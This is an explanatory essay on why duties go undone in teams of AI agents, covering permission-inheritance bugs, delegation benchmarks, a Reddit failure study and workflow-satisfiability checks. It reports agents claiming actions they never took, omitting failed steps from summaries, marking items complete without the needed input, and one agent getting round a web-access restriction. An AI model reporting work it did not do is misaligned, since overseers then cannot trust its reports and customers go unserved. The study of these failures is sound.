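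Claude Code users have reported similar trouble. *The Inheritance Paradox*, a personal blog post by Future with ML, lists four bug reports about workers that couldn't reach MCP tools, although according to the manual, a worker without a tool list would inherit them. The post suggests a common design flaw, but the circumstances of the reports differ, so each could equally have a separate cause.

Approvals can also fail to carry over between sessions. jwilger (2026), in *fix(opencode): delegate RGR approval to implementer sessions*, describes a project built on OpenCode in which an agent could edit the main program only after an approval step. The orchestrating agent obtained the approval, then started a worker to make the edit. But the project stored the approval with the orchestrator's session, so the worker still couldn't edit. The worker could see that something was wrong, but its attempts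 to get the approval again also failed. According to jwilger, those attempts encouraged the wrong kind of recovery.

The repair, which jwilger merged on 18 May 2026, is a good model for the cashier. The orchestrator's approval now creates a lease, a temporary permission for one kind of worker on one handoff. The worker gets the permission its duty needs, and unrelated sessions can't use the lease. Using the lease also uses up the orchestrator's allowance of one edit, so delegating the work doesn't turn one approved edit into two.

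### When nobody answers the request

A pending approval is harder to handle for a background worker, which runs while the user is doing something else. If the framework doesn't show the worker's request to anyone, the worker can't continue and has no refusal to report. *When AI Subagents Call MCP Tools, Who Owns the Permission Decision?*, a post on the website of the software vendor Permit.io, warns more generally that once work moves to background workers, the authority a worker actually has can quickly become disconnected from the place where the user gives approval, and it points to two Claude Code bug reports. Permit.io has a product to sell, so it isn't neutral, but a request could plausibly go unseen. A job that stalled for that reason would at least be easier to notice than one with a false report of success.

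Anthropic's intended rule for teammates is that their requests appear in the lead's session, and its release notes from early 2026 record several ways in which approvals and tools failed:

- Choosing "Always Allow" could save a rule that never matched again, so the user's permission had no lasting effect (fixed 10 March).
- Under some settings, Claude Code skipped the prompt for a tool that asks the user questions, and the tool ran with empty answers (fixed 5 March).
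- When an outside connector failed, its tools silently disappeared from the agent's list. Users have seen a notification since 5 March.
- A teammate's request for permission could crash the dialog in which the user was supposed to answer it (fixed 18 April).

The skipped questions are the most worrying of these, because nobody carried out the duty to ask the user and the agent still received a result. The crash was probably the least harmful in this respect, because a user is very unlikely to miss it.

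Anthropic also made some failures easier to notice. Since 10 April, an agent that calls a tool that exists but isn't available to it gets an explanation and advice on how to proceed. Since 17 April, a worker whose output stalls partway fails with an error after ten minutes instead of hanging silently. Nothing in the notes indicates that this timeout also applies to workers waiting for a person.

### When a worker comes back without its tools

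A worker in Claude Code can lose its tools through documented behaviour. If the lead messages a teammate that has stopped running inside its terminal, Claude Code restarts the teammate and restores any saved conversation. It also reapplies the teammate's definition, but if that definition came from a project folder, the user must have marked that specific folder as trusted. Trusting its parent folder isn't enough. The precaution makes sense because a stranger's project could otherwise supply instructions and tools for an agent on the user's machine.

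Without that trust, the teammate returns with none of the tools or instructions from its definition. It keeps only the tools that Claude Code gives every teammate of this kind, which let it send messages and, in many sessions, create tasks and update their status. So a restored cashier could mark "post the refund" as completed without being able to post it. Its conversation history might include refunds it posted earlier, which could make a false report more likely, though nobody seems to have tested this.

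Claude Code shows a notice when this happens, so a person watching can trust the folder. In an unattended run, the notice helps only if someone reads it before relying on the task list.

The same limit on a worker can also become apparent without anyone looking for it. In mid-2026, TomO reported a case from Cursor, another coding agent, in *Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks (e.g. write to `/tmp`)*. The main agent started three read-only workers to review parts of a program and told each one to save its findings in a temporary file. The workers couldn't write files, so they put the findings in their final messages. The main agent then looked for the files and got the error "File not found".

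Cursor's staff replied that the limit was intentional and suggested defining a custom worker that can write. They didn't take up TomO's other suggestion, a warning to the parent before the work starts. The missing files were noticed because the next step needed them. But in the billing team, no later duty depends on the refund, and the letter to the customer reads just as well if the refund was never made.

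A setting unrelated to file access can also remove a capability. In another thread on Cursor's forum, *Task tool not injected in IDE sessions; subagents unavailable (custom)*, a company's main agents had lost the tool for starting workers. A staff member suspected that the company's administrators had caused this by blocking a model that Cursor used to run the workers. Someone who checked only the agents' permissions would have found nothing wrong.

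### How often users report undone work

An issue report shows that a fault exists but not how common it is, because people report faults and don't report the times when the cashier gets its tool and posts the refund. For a broader view, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents.

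The researchers began with 120 posts that described an agent mishandling a task, and sorted the failures into categories. They then had a language model search larger samples for categories they had missed, and stopped when it found no more. The resulting scheme, MANDATE, has 23 categories. Finally, a language model extracted every passage that described a failure from the full set of posts and assigned each one a category. It found 6,623 such passages in 4,367 posts, which made up 2.7% of the collection.

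| What the user reported | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reported an action it never took | 679 | 10.3% |
| The agent stopped before the task was done | 301 | 4.5% |
| The agent was wrong about which tools it had | 204 | 3.1% |
| The agent met the target but missed its purpose | 127 | 1.9% |

False reports of action and early stops most closely match falsely completed and skipped work. Together they make up 980 passages, about 15% of the total. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later found that it had not updated one of them. Some of the passages about missed purposes also belong here, such as one about a support agent that marked tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were gone.

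The true number of reports is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand. Judged against their labels, the model's labels were 95% correct on average, but the model found only 66% of the failures. The researchers also left out posts about outages and about tasks beyond an agent's abilities, which may have excluded some cases of missing tools. The counts don't separate teams from single agents or show the cause of each failure, so permission faults could account for many of the 980 passages or very few.

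The counts also don't show how often users encounter each failure. To estimate that, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The categories' ranking in the survey was almost unrelated to their ranking on Reddit, with a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Unprompted recall was also a poor guide. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 participants could describe a specific failure, and their answers covered just 14 categories, although each category had happened to at least one participant. The survey's estimates are rough too, since only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

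Participants tended to rate a failure as more serious if they expected it to be hard to notice. They rated false reports of action as both serious and hard to notice, but early stops as fairly mild, at 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This suggests that people mind work left undone much less when the agent is open about it.

The survey also asked what participants would do after each failure. Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it leaned towards rewriting the instructions or checking the work by hand. Rewriting and checking are probably the better remedies when an agent has the tools it needs but uses them carelessly. But if the cashier never received the posting tool, better instructions can't make it post a refund, and anyone checking by hand will find the refund missing each time.

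## Assigning each duty to an agent that can perform it

Suppose the billing team now has a cashier with a working posting tool. The refund still depends on the planner, which must turn the manager's request into a duty, assign it to the cashier and give the cashier enough information to act. A mistake in any of these steps leaves the customer $40 short, even though the permissions are correct.

### From a request to an accepted duty

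| What the planner must do | A possible error | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the duty | It treats approval as the end of the job | No worker hears about the refund |
| Work out what the duty needs | It assumes that draft access to the ledger is enough | It looks for the wrong kind of worker |
| Find a worker with those capabilities | It picks the clerk, whose description mentions billing | The clerk writes another draft |
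| Pass on the necessary information | It leaves out the customer's account number | The cashier doesn't know where to send the money |
| Obtain acceptance | It mistakes the cashier's question about the account for a sign that work has started | The cashier waits and the planner moves on |

Researchers seem to have paid little attention to what an agent needs in order to perform a duty. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) observes that work on delegation mostly covers when to delegate and to whom, and largely leaves open which resources the worker should have. A planner that never lists a duty's requirements can only use the workers' descriptions to decide which of them should perform it.

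Passing on information is harder when the planner knows little about the subject. *Lost in Delegation* tested the same models both as planners that delegated searches and as agents that used the tools directly. On questions about events after a model's training data ended, delegating could lower accuracy substantially, while direct tool use worked much better. Distorted requests were one recurring cause of the lower accuracy.

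Workers often have no separate step for accepting a duty. When a worker sends back only its final message, the planner has to read it to tell whether it is a refusal, a question or a report of finished work, because all three arrive in the same form.

### A simulated company with eleven agents

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* tests most of these steps together, using a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent sees only the tools for its role and has its own login for each business system, so a system rejects calls from the wrong agent. A task starts with an instruction to one agent, which does its part and asks other agents to do the rest. Of the 300 tasks, 200 involve changing business records and 100 ask finance, legal or procurement agents to rule on a request.

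For the tasks that change records, three language models compare each agent's tool calls and the resulting database changes with a reference solution, and the majority decides whether the agent passes. An agent therefore gains nothing by claiming work it hasn't done. A task passes only if every agent involved passes.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best of the 12 models, completing 62.0% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 57.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7%. The other nine models each completed less than half. The study dates from May 2026, so current models may do better.

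The researchers note that strong models often passed more than 80% of the time in individual roles, and conclude that the main problem is coordination between the agents. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because if three agents each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even with perfect coordination.

The results for tasks in three parts are more telling:

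| Share of tasks with no failure so far | After part 1 | After part 2 | After part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing records | 77.3% | 61.4% | 24.5% |
| Ruling on requests | 61.4% | 30.1% | 22.3% |

When the job was to change records, about four in five of the tasks that had succeeded so far also passed the second part, but only two in five passed the third. The last part often combines emails, a calendar entry and a handoff to another specialist, so it has more ways to fail than an ordinary step.

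From the records of these runs, the researchers describe three classes of delegation failure, through examples instead of counts:

- **The agent doesn't delegate.** It skips a required handoff, sometimes even when the instruction names the colleague.
- **The agent passes on too little.** One example is the worker, mentioned earlier, that never received the text of its article.
- **The agent delegates at the wrong time.** One agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) that didn't exist yet. It created the branch later but never repeated the request.

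Even if a planner gets everything else right, a duty can go undone because of bad timing. If the billing planner asks the cashier to issue a refund before the reviewer has approved it, the cashier will rightly refuse, and the refund won't be issued unless the planner asks again.

Some agents skip the handoff because they try to finish alone. In one task, an agent running on Qwen3.5-122B had to send an email, create a calendar event and pass an article update to the knowledge-base specialist. It understood what the job required and did the first two parts correctly, but it didn't recognize that it needed the specialist for the update. It attempted the update itself without the necessary tools, and the article remained unchanged.

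An agent can also leave its own duty undone. An agent running on GPT-5.4 used the wrong identifier for a calendar, got a clear error message, and carried on with the rest of the task. Its final summary listed the other work but didn't mention the missing meeting. This is silent non-execution, even though the routing and the permissions were both right. In another run, an agent in the same role was refused permission to send an email from someone else's address. It reported the email and the steps after it as undone, so a manager could act on the report.

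### Leads that contact nobody

The agents in that company all worked for one employer. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations, each with private files, tools and passwords. They collected more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, ranging from shared legal work to competitive negotiation, and sorted the problems into 20 failure modes. The agents ran on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

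The legal scenarios are most like the billing team because all the agents in them share a goal. A lead agent has to produce a document, and two to four specialists hold some of the material it needs. The lead can look up the specialists in a directory and message them, and only the lead can file the finished work. The researchers varied whether the assignment specified which documents were missing and who held them.

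Leads mostly contacted a specialist when the assignment named what that specialist held, and listing the specialist in the directory made little difference. In one run, the lead had to prepare a notice telling a client to preserve evidence. It contacted none of the four available agents, reasoning that they had "no role in this deliverable", and recorded the item as complete. Another lead, reviewing an employee handbook, contacted neither of its two colleagues because it thought it shouldn't share confidential work with agents that hadn't asked for it. It also recorded the item as complete. Both leads considered whether other agents might want their work, but apparently not whether those agents might have something the leads needed.

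The scores barely reflected this. The two documents earned 0.75 and 0.87 out of 1 because the grading covered the finished text, and a lead agent could meet much of the grading criteria from its own files. The same would happen to a billing report graded on how clearly it explained the refund.

Other leads disclosed the gap but gave the wrong reason for it. A lead working on a zoning report wrote that nobody had supplied the local ordinance, although the only other agent in the run held it. In a customer-records task, a lead marked a case as pending because four departments "did not issue records", but it had never messaged one of them. A manager reading these explanations learns that something is missing, but if they believe them, they will look for the document elsewhere or wait for a reply to a question that no agent asked.

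Even when leads asked a colleague for information, they often filed their work before the colleague replied, and the share of runs in which this happened rose with team size. In another case, every duty had an agent that could perform it, but the coordinator obtained a legal decision that set limits on a customer's discount and never passed it to the agent that maintained the customer's record.

We can't tell from this study how common these failures are. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated labelling, checked the important cases by hand, and limit their claims to which failures occur. One of the few counts they report is of 46 runs in which a Codex lead sent no messages. The lead didn't mention the agents in its directory in any of those runs, so it more likely overlooked them than decided against asking them.

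### What the planner writes in the handoff

A planner that contacts the right worker still has to decide what to tell it. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision separately. In each of 110 scenarios, a model receives a list of roles and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. It must give each role exactly the pieces that role needs, once by listing their numbers and once by writing the prompts. One piece is a distraction, such as advice on formatting prompts, which could help the planner but is useless to the workers.

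The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7%. These figures understate the models' ability because one misplaced piece fails the whole scenario. When listing the pieces by number, Claude Fable 5 included 95.6% of those the roles needed but passed only 38.6% of the time.

One type of mistake concerned file ownership. In one arrangement, two planning agents work on PLAN.md and two coding agents work on SOLUTION.md. Two pieces of information cover the handoff of these files. On average, the 27 models gave the first to a role that shouldn't have it 23.7% of the time and the second 26.6% of the time. They failed to give them to a role that needed them 7.6% and 9.6% of the time, respectively.

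Omitting instructions is more likely to leave a duty undone than sending them to the wrong agent. The cashier can still post a refund if the clerk also receives the instructions for it, but if the cashier doesn't receive them, it may not know that it has anything to do. Misdirected instructions are still a security problem and can make two agents do the same work.

Models were particularly bad at passing on background shared by several roles. Depending on the arrangement, they left it out for 12% to 39% of worker roles and 17% to 45% of reviewer roles. A reviewer without this background would have trouble noticing that required work is missing. Some models put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the worker would find it only after opening the file.

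More reasoning didn't reliably help. Three small models did no better when they first listed what each role needed. On a smaller set of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 19 with a medium amount of reasoning and 16 with a high amount. Sun and colleagues scored the prompts without running the workers, so some of these errors might do no harm in practice. For example, a cashier without an account number could ask for it, if the planner reads and answers the question.

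### What a list of agents' mistakes can miss

Many of these failures have counterparts in MAST, an older classification of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from the behaviour of seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. Six of its 14 failure modes come closest to a duty left undone. In the billing team, they might look like this:

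- **Disobeying the role specification:** the clerk takes on the cashier's work.
- **Failing to ask for clarification:** the cashier has no account number and doesn't request one.
- **Withholding information:** the reviewer doesn't mention that the approval has expired.
- **Mismatch between reasoning and action:** the clerk decides to post the refund but writes a draft.
- **Premature termination:** the planner ends the job before anyone posts the refund.
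- **No or incomplete verification:** nobody checks the ledger.

These labels describe what agents did wrong, so they poorly fit a duty that no agent could have performed. The original billing team, for example, had no cashier. An annotator reading the transcript would probably label the clerk's false report as a mismatch and the planner's trust in it as incomplete verification, and both labels would be correct. But if a developer fixed both problems, the clerk would say that it can't post refunds, the planner would look for another worker and find none, and the customer would still be waiting for the money, even though no agent had made a mistake to label.

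A transcript shows which tools the agents used but not necessarily which tools they could have used, so an investigator also needs to see the team's permissions.

Some of the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues show how useful that information is, because the researchers controlled which agents had the crucial capability. In one task, a team had to change a company's business records. The average score was 0.95 when the agent responsible for the change had the necessary password and 0.12 when no agent had it. In another, four agents had to answer a question about a recent event:

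| Who had web access | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every agent | 1.00 |
| Only the Codex agent | 1.00 |
| Only the Cursor agent | 0.67 |
| No agent | 0.33 |

Someone who saw only the low scores couldn't tell whether the team lacked web access or had failed to use it. Teams without access scored above zero because one agent got around the restriction by using a search service from its model's provider.

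The Cursor result includes a mistake that better routing wouldn't have fixed. In one run, the Cursor agent was the only one with web access, and the lead correctly asked it for the result of the 2026 football World Cup. The agent tried its built-in tool for fetching pages twice, was blocked both times, and replied that it had no usable access. It never tried a command-line request, which is how a Codex agent in the same position found the answer.

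### Owners, capability records and explicit answers

A developer can make the planner's choice more reliable by naming an owner for each duty before the run. This mainly helps with duties that the planner would otherwise omit or keep for itself. The legal scenarios give some support for this, since leads were more likely to contact specialists when the assignment named what the specialists held.

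However, naming a duty's owner in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the owner receives the duty. Agents in the simulated company sometimes skipped colleagues that their instructions had named, and models in PerspectiveGap often confused the owners of two similar files. It is probably safer for the orchestrating program to send each duty directly to its owner. The developer still has to choose an owner that has the necessary tools. If the developer assigns refunds to the clerk, which can't issue them, the program will send every refund to the wrong agent.

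Matching duties to recorded capabilities addresses that problem. The planner or the developer lists what each duty needs, and the program looks for a worker that has all of it. The refund needs permission to post to the ledger, so the search returns the cashier even if the clerk's description sounds more suitable. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes a simple version of this idea by instructing the planner not to give read-only workers tasks that involve writing. But this rule is still an instruction in a prompt, so the planner has to know which workers are read-only and remember to apply it.

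In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the type of information matters. They had 11 models act as planners that could hand parts of a task to one another. They used earlier test runs to find the model with the highest success rate for each of seven skills, then counted how often planners chose that model.

| What the planner knew about the other models | Best-suited model chosen |
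|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on developers' claims and public rankings | 7.5% |
| Written assessments by two other language models | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, included in the planner's instructions | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, available only on request | 29.5% |

Records of past performance were more useful for choosing an agent than descriptions were, and profiles based on developers' claims led to worse choices than no information. Even the best method led to the right choice less than a third of the time, which is a good reason to have a program match duties to agents when the requirements are clear.

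Better choices didn't improve the finished work in this experiment, partly, I suspect, because planners rarely delegated.

When they had only the names, they did so 0.02 to 0.41 times per task, depending on the task type. The stakes were also lower than for permissions, because a model with a poor record may still solve a problem, whereas the clerk can never post a refund.

The reliability of a capability record depends on its source. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) warns that agents competing for work have an incentive to exaggerate their abilities, and distinguishes capabilities that agents claim from those that someone else has confirmed. Agents within one company have less reason to exaggerate, but their descriptions can still be out of date. The record should therefore show the tools each worker has in the current run, since inherited permission rules can remove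 a tool that the worker's definition lists.

Some planners can create a suitable worker instead of searching for one. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), another benchmark, the main agent chooses each new worker's tools and folders, but it can grant access only to folders that it can use itself. If a company applied the same limit to tools, a planner that can't post refunds couldn't create a cashier that can. To keep the roles strictly separate, a person or a program would still have to set up the cashier in advance.

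The remaining remedy is to make each worker accept or refuse a duty before starting it. The program would keep the refund open until a worker accepts it, and would pass any refusal to the planner with the reason. This would catch problems that a capability record doesn't show, such as a missing account number or an approval that hasn't arrived yet. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* proposes a related contract, in which a request can set a budget and a deadline and require the worker to "fail explicitly" if it can't deliver.

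A worker's answer can be wrong. The clerk might accept the refund task and then write another draft, and the Cursor agent refused a task it could have done. Comparing each answer with the capability record would expose both errors. The program can reject an acceptance from a worker that lacks the posting tool and flag a refusal from a worker that has it. It also needs to stop the planner from closing the job while an answer is outstanding, because leads often filed their work without waiting for a reply.

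## Checking before a run that every duty can be performed

A program that compares a worker's answer with its capability record catches a bad assignment only after the job has started. The same program can compare the whole plan with the permissions before any agent starts, when fixing a mistake only requires editing the plan. This comparison, called a static check, would have caught the billing team's missing refund if someone had written down what posting a refund requires.

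### The fit test

The check uses three pieces of information:

- need(d) is the set of capabilities that duty d requires.
- have(a) is the set of capabilities that agent a holds in this run.
- assign(d) is the agent to which the plan gives duty d.

The plan fits if, for every duty d:

need(d) ⊆ have(assign(d))

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, so a duty fails the check if its agent lacks even one required capability.

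Two weaker tests are easy to run by mistake. One checks whether any single agent holds everything the duty requires, even if the plan gives the duty to a different agent. The other checks whether the team's combined capabilities cover the duty. Every duty that passes the full test also passes both of these, but a duty can pass either of them and still go undone.

Suppose that in the original four-agent billing team, which has no cashier, the planner assigns the investigator to find the charge and draft the correction, the reviewer to handle approval, and the clerk to issue the refund and notify the customer.

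| Duty | Requires | Assigned to | Assigned agent has it all | Some agent has it all | Team has it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the charge | Read ledger, read customer records | Investigator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft the correction | Read ledger, write drafts | Investigator | No | Yes (clerk) | Yes |
| Approve the correction | Read ledger, approve corrections | Reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
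| Post the refund | Post to ledger | Clerk | No | No | No |
| Notify the customer | Read customer records, send mail | Clerk | No | No | Yes |
| **Duties that pass** | | | **2 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **4 of 5** |

A manager who checks only whether the team has the necessary access would conclude that four of the five duties are safe, but the agents can perform only two of them as assigned.

Moving the draft from the investigator to the clerk raises the count to three. No other reassignment helps, because no agent can perform either of the remaining duties alone.

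The notice is a gap as well as the refund, because the investigator can look up the customer's address but can't send mail, and the clerk can send mail but can't look up the address. The company could split the duty, so that the investigator finds the address and the clerk writes and sends the letter. That keeps each agent's access small, but the address then has to pass through the planner, and the TeamBench results show that a lot can be lost in that kind of handoff. Alternatively, the company could let the clerk read customer records, which removes the handoff but gives every customer's details to an agent that can send mail. Splitting the duty seems better here, but it works only because looking up an address and sending a letter are separate operations. If the mail tool fetched the address itself, using the sender's own access, the clerk would need both permissions.

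Splitting the refund between agents can't help, because no agent on the team has any of the permissions required. The company has to give an agent permission to post the refund or have a person do it.

### The test as an algorithm

A program can run the test and name the problem at the same time:

1. List the duties that the job requires. If the plan leaves one out, report it as never assigned.
2. For each assigned duty, remove everything in have(assign(d)) from need(d). If nothing is left, the duty fits.
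3. If something is left, look for other agents that hold everything in need(d). If there are any, report misrouting and name them.
4. If there are none, compare need(d) with the pooled capabilities of the team. If the pool covers it, report a gap that the developer might close by splitting the duty or adding a permission.
5. If the pool doesn't cover it, report the capabilities that nobody holds.

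The orchestrating program then starts the job only once every duty has an agent that can perform it. This check takes little computation because the program compares each duty with each agent at most once, so the billing team needs at most 20 comparisons.

The list in step 1 has to come from the job, since the planner's own list may be incomplete. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule for agents that change engineering designs, under which at least one planned activity must cover each required obligation. They call this rule "necessary but insufficient", because an activity can still lack a prerequisite or conflict with another activity.

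Mistakes in the sets can let a bad plan pass the check. If the developer records a single capability called "ledger access", the clerk's permission to write drafts will count as permission to post refunds. Reading, drafting and posting therefore need separate names. The sets should also record limits, since an agent that can post up to $25 can't refund $40.

An empty list is more dangerous. If nobody fills in need(d) for the refund, the refund passes with any agent, because the empty set is contained in every set. Wang and colleagues' design explicitly excludes this case, since a check can't end in approval until someone has established what it must cover. A fit test can follow the same rule by reporting "unknown" for a duty without a list.

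The program should read have(a) from the framework's final permissions, because a check against the agents' definitions would have missed that the OpenCode editor had lost a tool.

### Whether the planner can reach a capable agent

A cashier with the right tool can't perform its duty unless the planner can send it work. OpenCode's "task" permission, for example, can hide a worker from a planner. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) includes this condition in a formal model of organisations. In the model, an agent may play a role only if its capabilities include everything the role requires. This is the same check as in the fit test, but it applies to the role as a whole, so an agent can qualify for its role and still receive a duty it can't perform.

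The model defines four properties that an organisation may have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Well-defined | Some role is in charge of every objective |
| Successful | Some role is in charge of every objective, and the organisation is capable of achieving it |
| Good | If the organisation is capable of achieving something and some roles are in charge of it, those roles can delegate it to agents that are capable |
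| Efficient | If nobody in the role in charge is capable, they pass the objective to a subordinate role whose agent is known to be capable |

Write C(φ) for "the organisation is capable of achieving φ" and I(Z, φ) for "the roles in group Z must take the initiative on φ". Slightly simplified, an organisation is good if:

C(φ) and I(Z, φ) ⇒ there is a group of roles U such that Z can delegate to U, and the agents playing U are capable of φ

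This is an if-then statement, and its condition isn't met for refunds because the billing team can't post them. The missing permission therefore doesn't stop the team from being a "good organization", but the refund does violate the "successful" property. A developer who borrows these definitions needs "successful" to confirm that the capability exists and "good organization" to confirm that the duty can reach it.

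In the model, what an organisation can achieve also depends on its members' pooled capabilities. In an example from the Dutch gas market, a trader buys gas, a shipper transports it and a local manager controls the flow. None of them could supply gas alone, but the organisation can, because its shared knowledge includes how to divide supplying gas into these three tasks. The billing team can likewise pool its access to notify the customer, but only after someone has split that task into two duties.

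At first, a state monopolist directs the other companies in the gas market. When the monopolist disappears, they have to divide the tasks among themselves. Dignum and Dignum write that if nobody knew who could do what, the companies would find the right division only by "exhaustive trial and error". A planner that sends a refund to each worker in turn is also using trial and error, which works only if the planner can see each failed attempt. When the clerk reports that it has entered the refund, the planner stops searching at the wrong agent.

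### Keeping the drafter, approver and poster apart

Suppose the company now adds a rule that drafting the correction, approving it and posting the refund must each be done by a different agent. Only the clerk can write drafts and only the reviewer can approve them, so only a third agent could use the permission to post the refund.

| Who receives the permission | Result |
|---|---|
| Clerk | No valid plan, because the clerk would have to draft and post |
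| Reviewer | No valid plan, because the reviewer would have to approve and post |
| Investigator | Valid |
| Planner | Meets the rule, but the planner could then both decide on a refund and make it |
| New cashier | Valid |

Using the investigator is cheaper because the company doesn't need another agent, but a cashier that sees only approved corrections is safer. The investigator reads customer records, which may contain text that customers wrote, and a stray instruction in that text could then reach an agent that can move money.

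If the clerk receives the permission and the company splits the notice, every duty passes the fit test, but the team still can't finish the job without breaking the rule. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, point out that this can happen to any group whose members together have permission for every step. They call the general problem workflow satisfiability: deciding whether the steps can be assigned to users who have permission to perform them, while meeting constraints such as "different people must perform these two steps".

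*On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) defines a plan as authorised if every step goes to a user who may perform it, and valid if it also satisfies the constraints. The fit test checks whether a plan is authorised. An authorised plan is valid if it also follows the rule about drafting, approving and posting.

Their definitions assume that every step has at least one authorised user, so they don't cover the original team, in which nobody can post refunds. Before using an algorithm from this research, a developer should run the fit test's search for capable agents.

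Even when a valid plan exists, the planner may not use it. If both the clerk and the cashier could post refunds, a plan in which the cashier posts would be valid, but the permissions would also let the planner send the refund to the clerk that drafted the correction. The company can prevent this by checking the actual assignment against the rule or, more simply, by giving only the cashier permission to post.

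### How hard it is to find a valid plan

With n agents and k duties, there are n^k possible plans. The billing team with a cashier has five agents, and splitting the notice gives it six duties, so there are 5^6 = 15,625 plans. A computer can try all of them almost instantly. Ten agents and 20 duties would give 10^20 plans, which is far too many to try.

Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and probably none exists. It stays hard even if every constraint only requires two steps to have different users. Their proof starts from graph colouring, the problem of colouring points with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points share one. Each point becomes a step, each colour a user, and each connection a rule that two steps need different users. A fast method for assigning users could therefore also colour graphs quickly.

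The proof relies on workflows with many more steps than users, which are rare in offices. Wang and Li therefore looked for a method that is fast when the number of steps, k, is small. Suppose the only constraints are that certain steps need different users. If at least k users may perform a step, a planner can leave that step until last, because the other k − 1 steps use at most k − 1 users, which leaves at least one authorised user free. Only steps with fewer than k authorised users need a search, and they allow at most k^k combinations. The running time grows in proportion to k^(k+1) times the size of the input.

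Crampton and colleagues found a much faster method, which considers every group of steps that a single user could perform. With k steps, there are 2^k such groups. For n users and c constraints, the method takes time of roughly 2^k × (c + n²). For 20 steps, the factor that depends on k falls from about 2 × 10^27 to about one million. Crampton and colleagues also proved that no method can be much faster unless a widely believed hypothesis about the difficulty of logic problems is false.

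Teams of AI agents may be harder to check than offices because they can easily have five agents and dozens of duties, which is closer to the graph-colouring case. But separation rules usually cover only a few sensitive duties, so the program can settle each of the others with the fit test alone. In the billing team, three duties need to be considered together, and five agents can share them in at most 125 ways. Larger teams can use standard software for solving logic problems. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017) describes this approach.

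The form of the rules affects the difficulty of the check more than their number. In an example by Wang and Li, the people who review a grant proposal must have no conflict of interest with the person who prepared it. If the organisation can list any pairs of people as conflicting, there is probably no checking method that is fast whenever the number of steps is small. Rules about groups are easier to check. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) gives a practical algorithm for cases where users fall into groups and the rules don't depend on which group is which. One such rule would be that the drafter and the approver must run on models from different companies.

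### When an agent drops out

Some systems choose an agent for each duty only when the duty is ready to start. Crampton and colleagues note that such a system has to repeat the check at every choice, keeping earlier assignments fixed, because an allowed choice can leave no agent permitted to perform a later duty.

Wang and Li give an example with two steps that different people must perform. Alice may perform either step, Bob only the first and Carl only the second. If Alice performs the first step and Carl then becomes unavailable, nobody can finish, because only Alice still has permission for the second step and she has already performed the first. If Bob performs the first step, either Alice or Carl can finish. When two agents could both perform a duty, it is therefore often wise to assign it to the one that can perform fewer other duties.

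The billing team can't make that kind of choice because each duty has exactly one capable agent. Losing any agent that still has work to do stops the job. Strict least privilege tends to produce teams like this. A developer can find the weak points by removing each agent in turn and repeating the check, then decide which duties should have a second capable agent. This covers only losses before the job starts. If agents can drop out partway through, the check has to consider every order in which that might happen, and Wang and Li proved that this version is in an even harder class of problems.

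### Permissions that arrive late or expire

The fit test treats each agent's capabilities as fixed, but some permissions last for only part of a run. In the OpenCode project with an approval step, for example, the worker can't edit until approval gives it a single-edit lease, so the result of a check would depend on whether it was done at the start of the run or just after approval.

Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006), in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, studied this problem for people using a shared computer system. They argue that a system should assign a person an obligation only if that person will have the privileges to fulfil it when it is due. Each obligation specifies a person, an action, the objects involved and a period in which the person must act. The system is "accountable" if everyone can fulfil their obligations as long as everyone else does too. If an obligation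 in an accountable system goes unfulfilled, someone who didn't act is at fault.

This guarantee can be strong, meaning that a person can act at any moment in the period set for the duty, or weak, meaning only that the person can act at the deadline. Irwin and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who must read a file between times 10 and 20, and Bob, who must give her permission between times 5 and 15. If Alice tries at time 12 and Bob waits until time 14, her attempt fails although neither has broken a rule, so the arrangement is not strongly accountable. It is weakly accountable because she will have permission by time 20 unless Bob has neglected his duty.

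Weak accountability is enough for an orchestrating program that keeps retrying a duty until the deadline. A worker that tries once and then sends its final message needs strong accountability. So does a planner that never repeats a request it made too early, like one agent in the simulated company. In the billing team, the simplest solution is to start the refund posting period only after the approval period ends.

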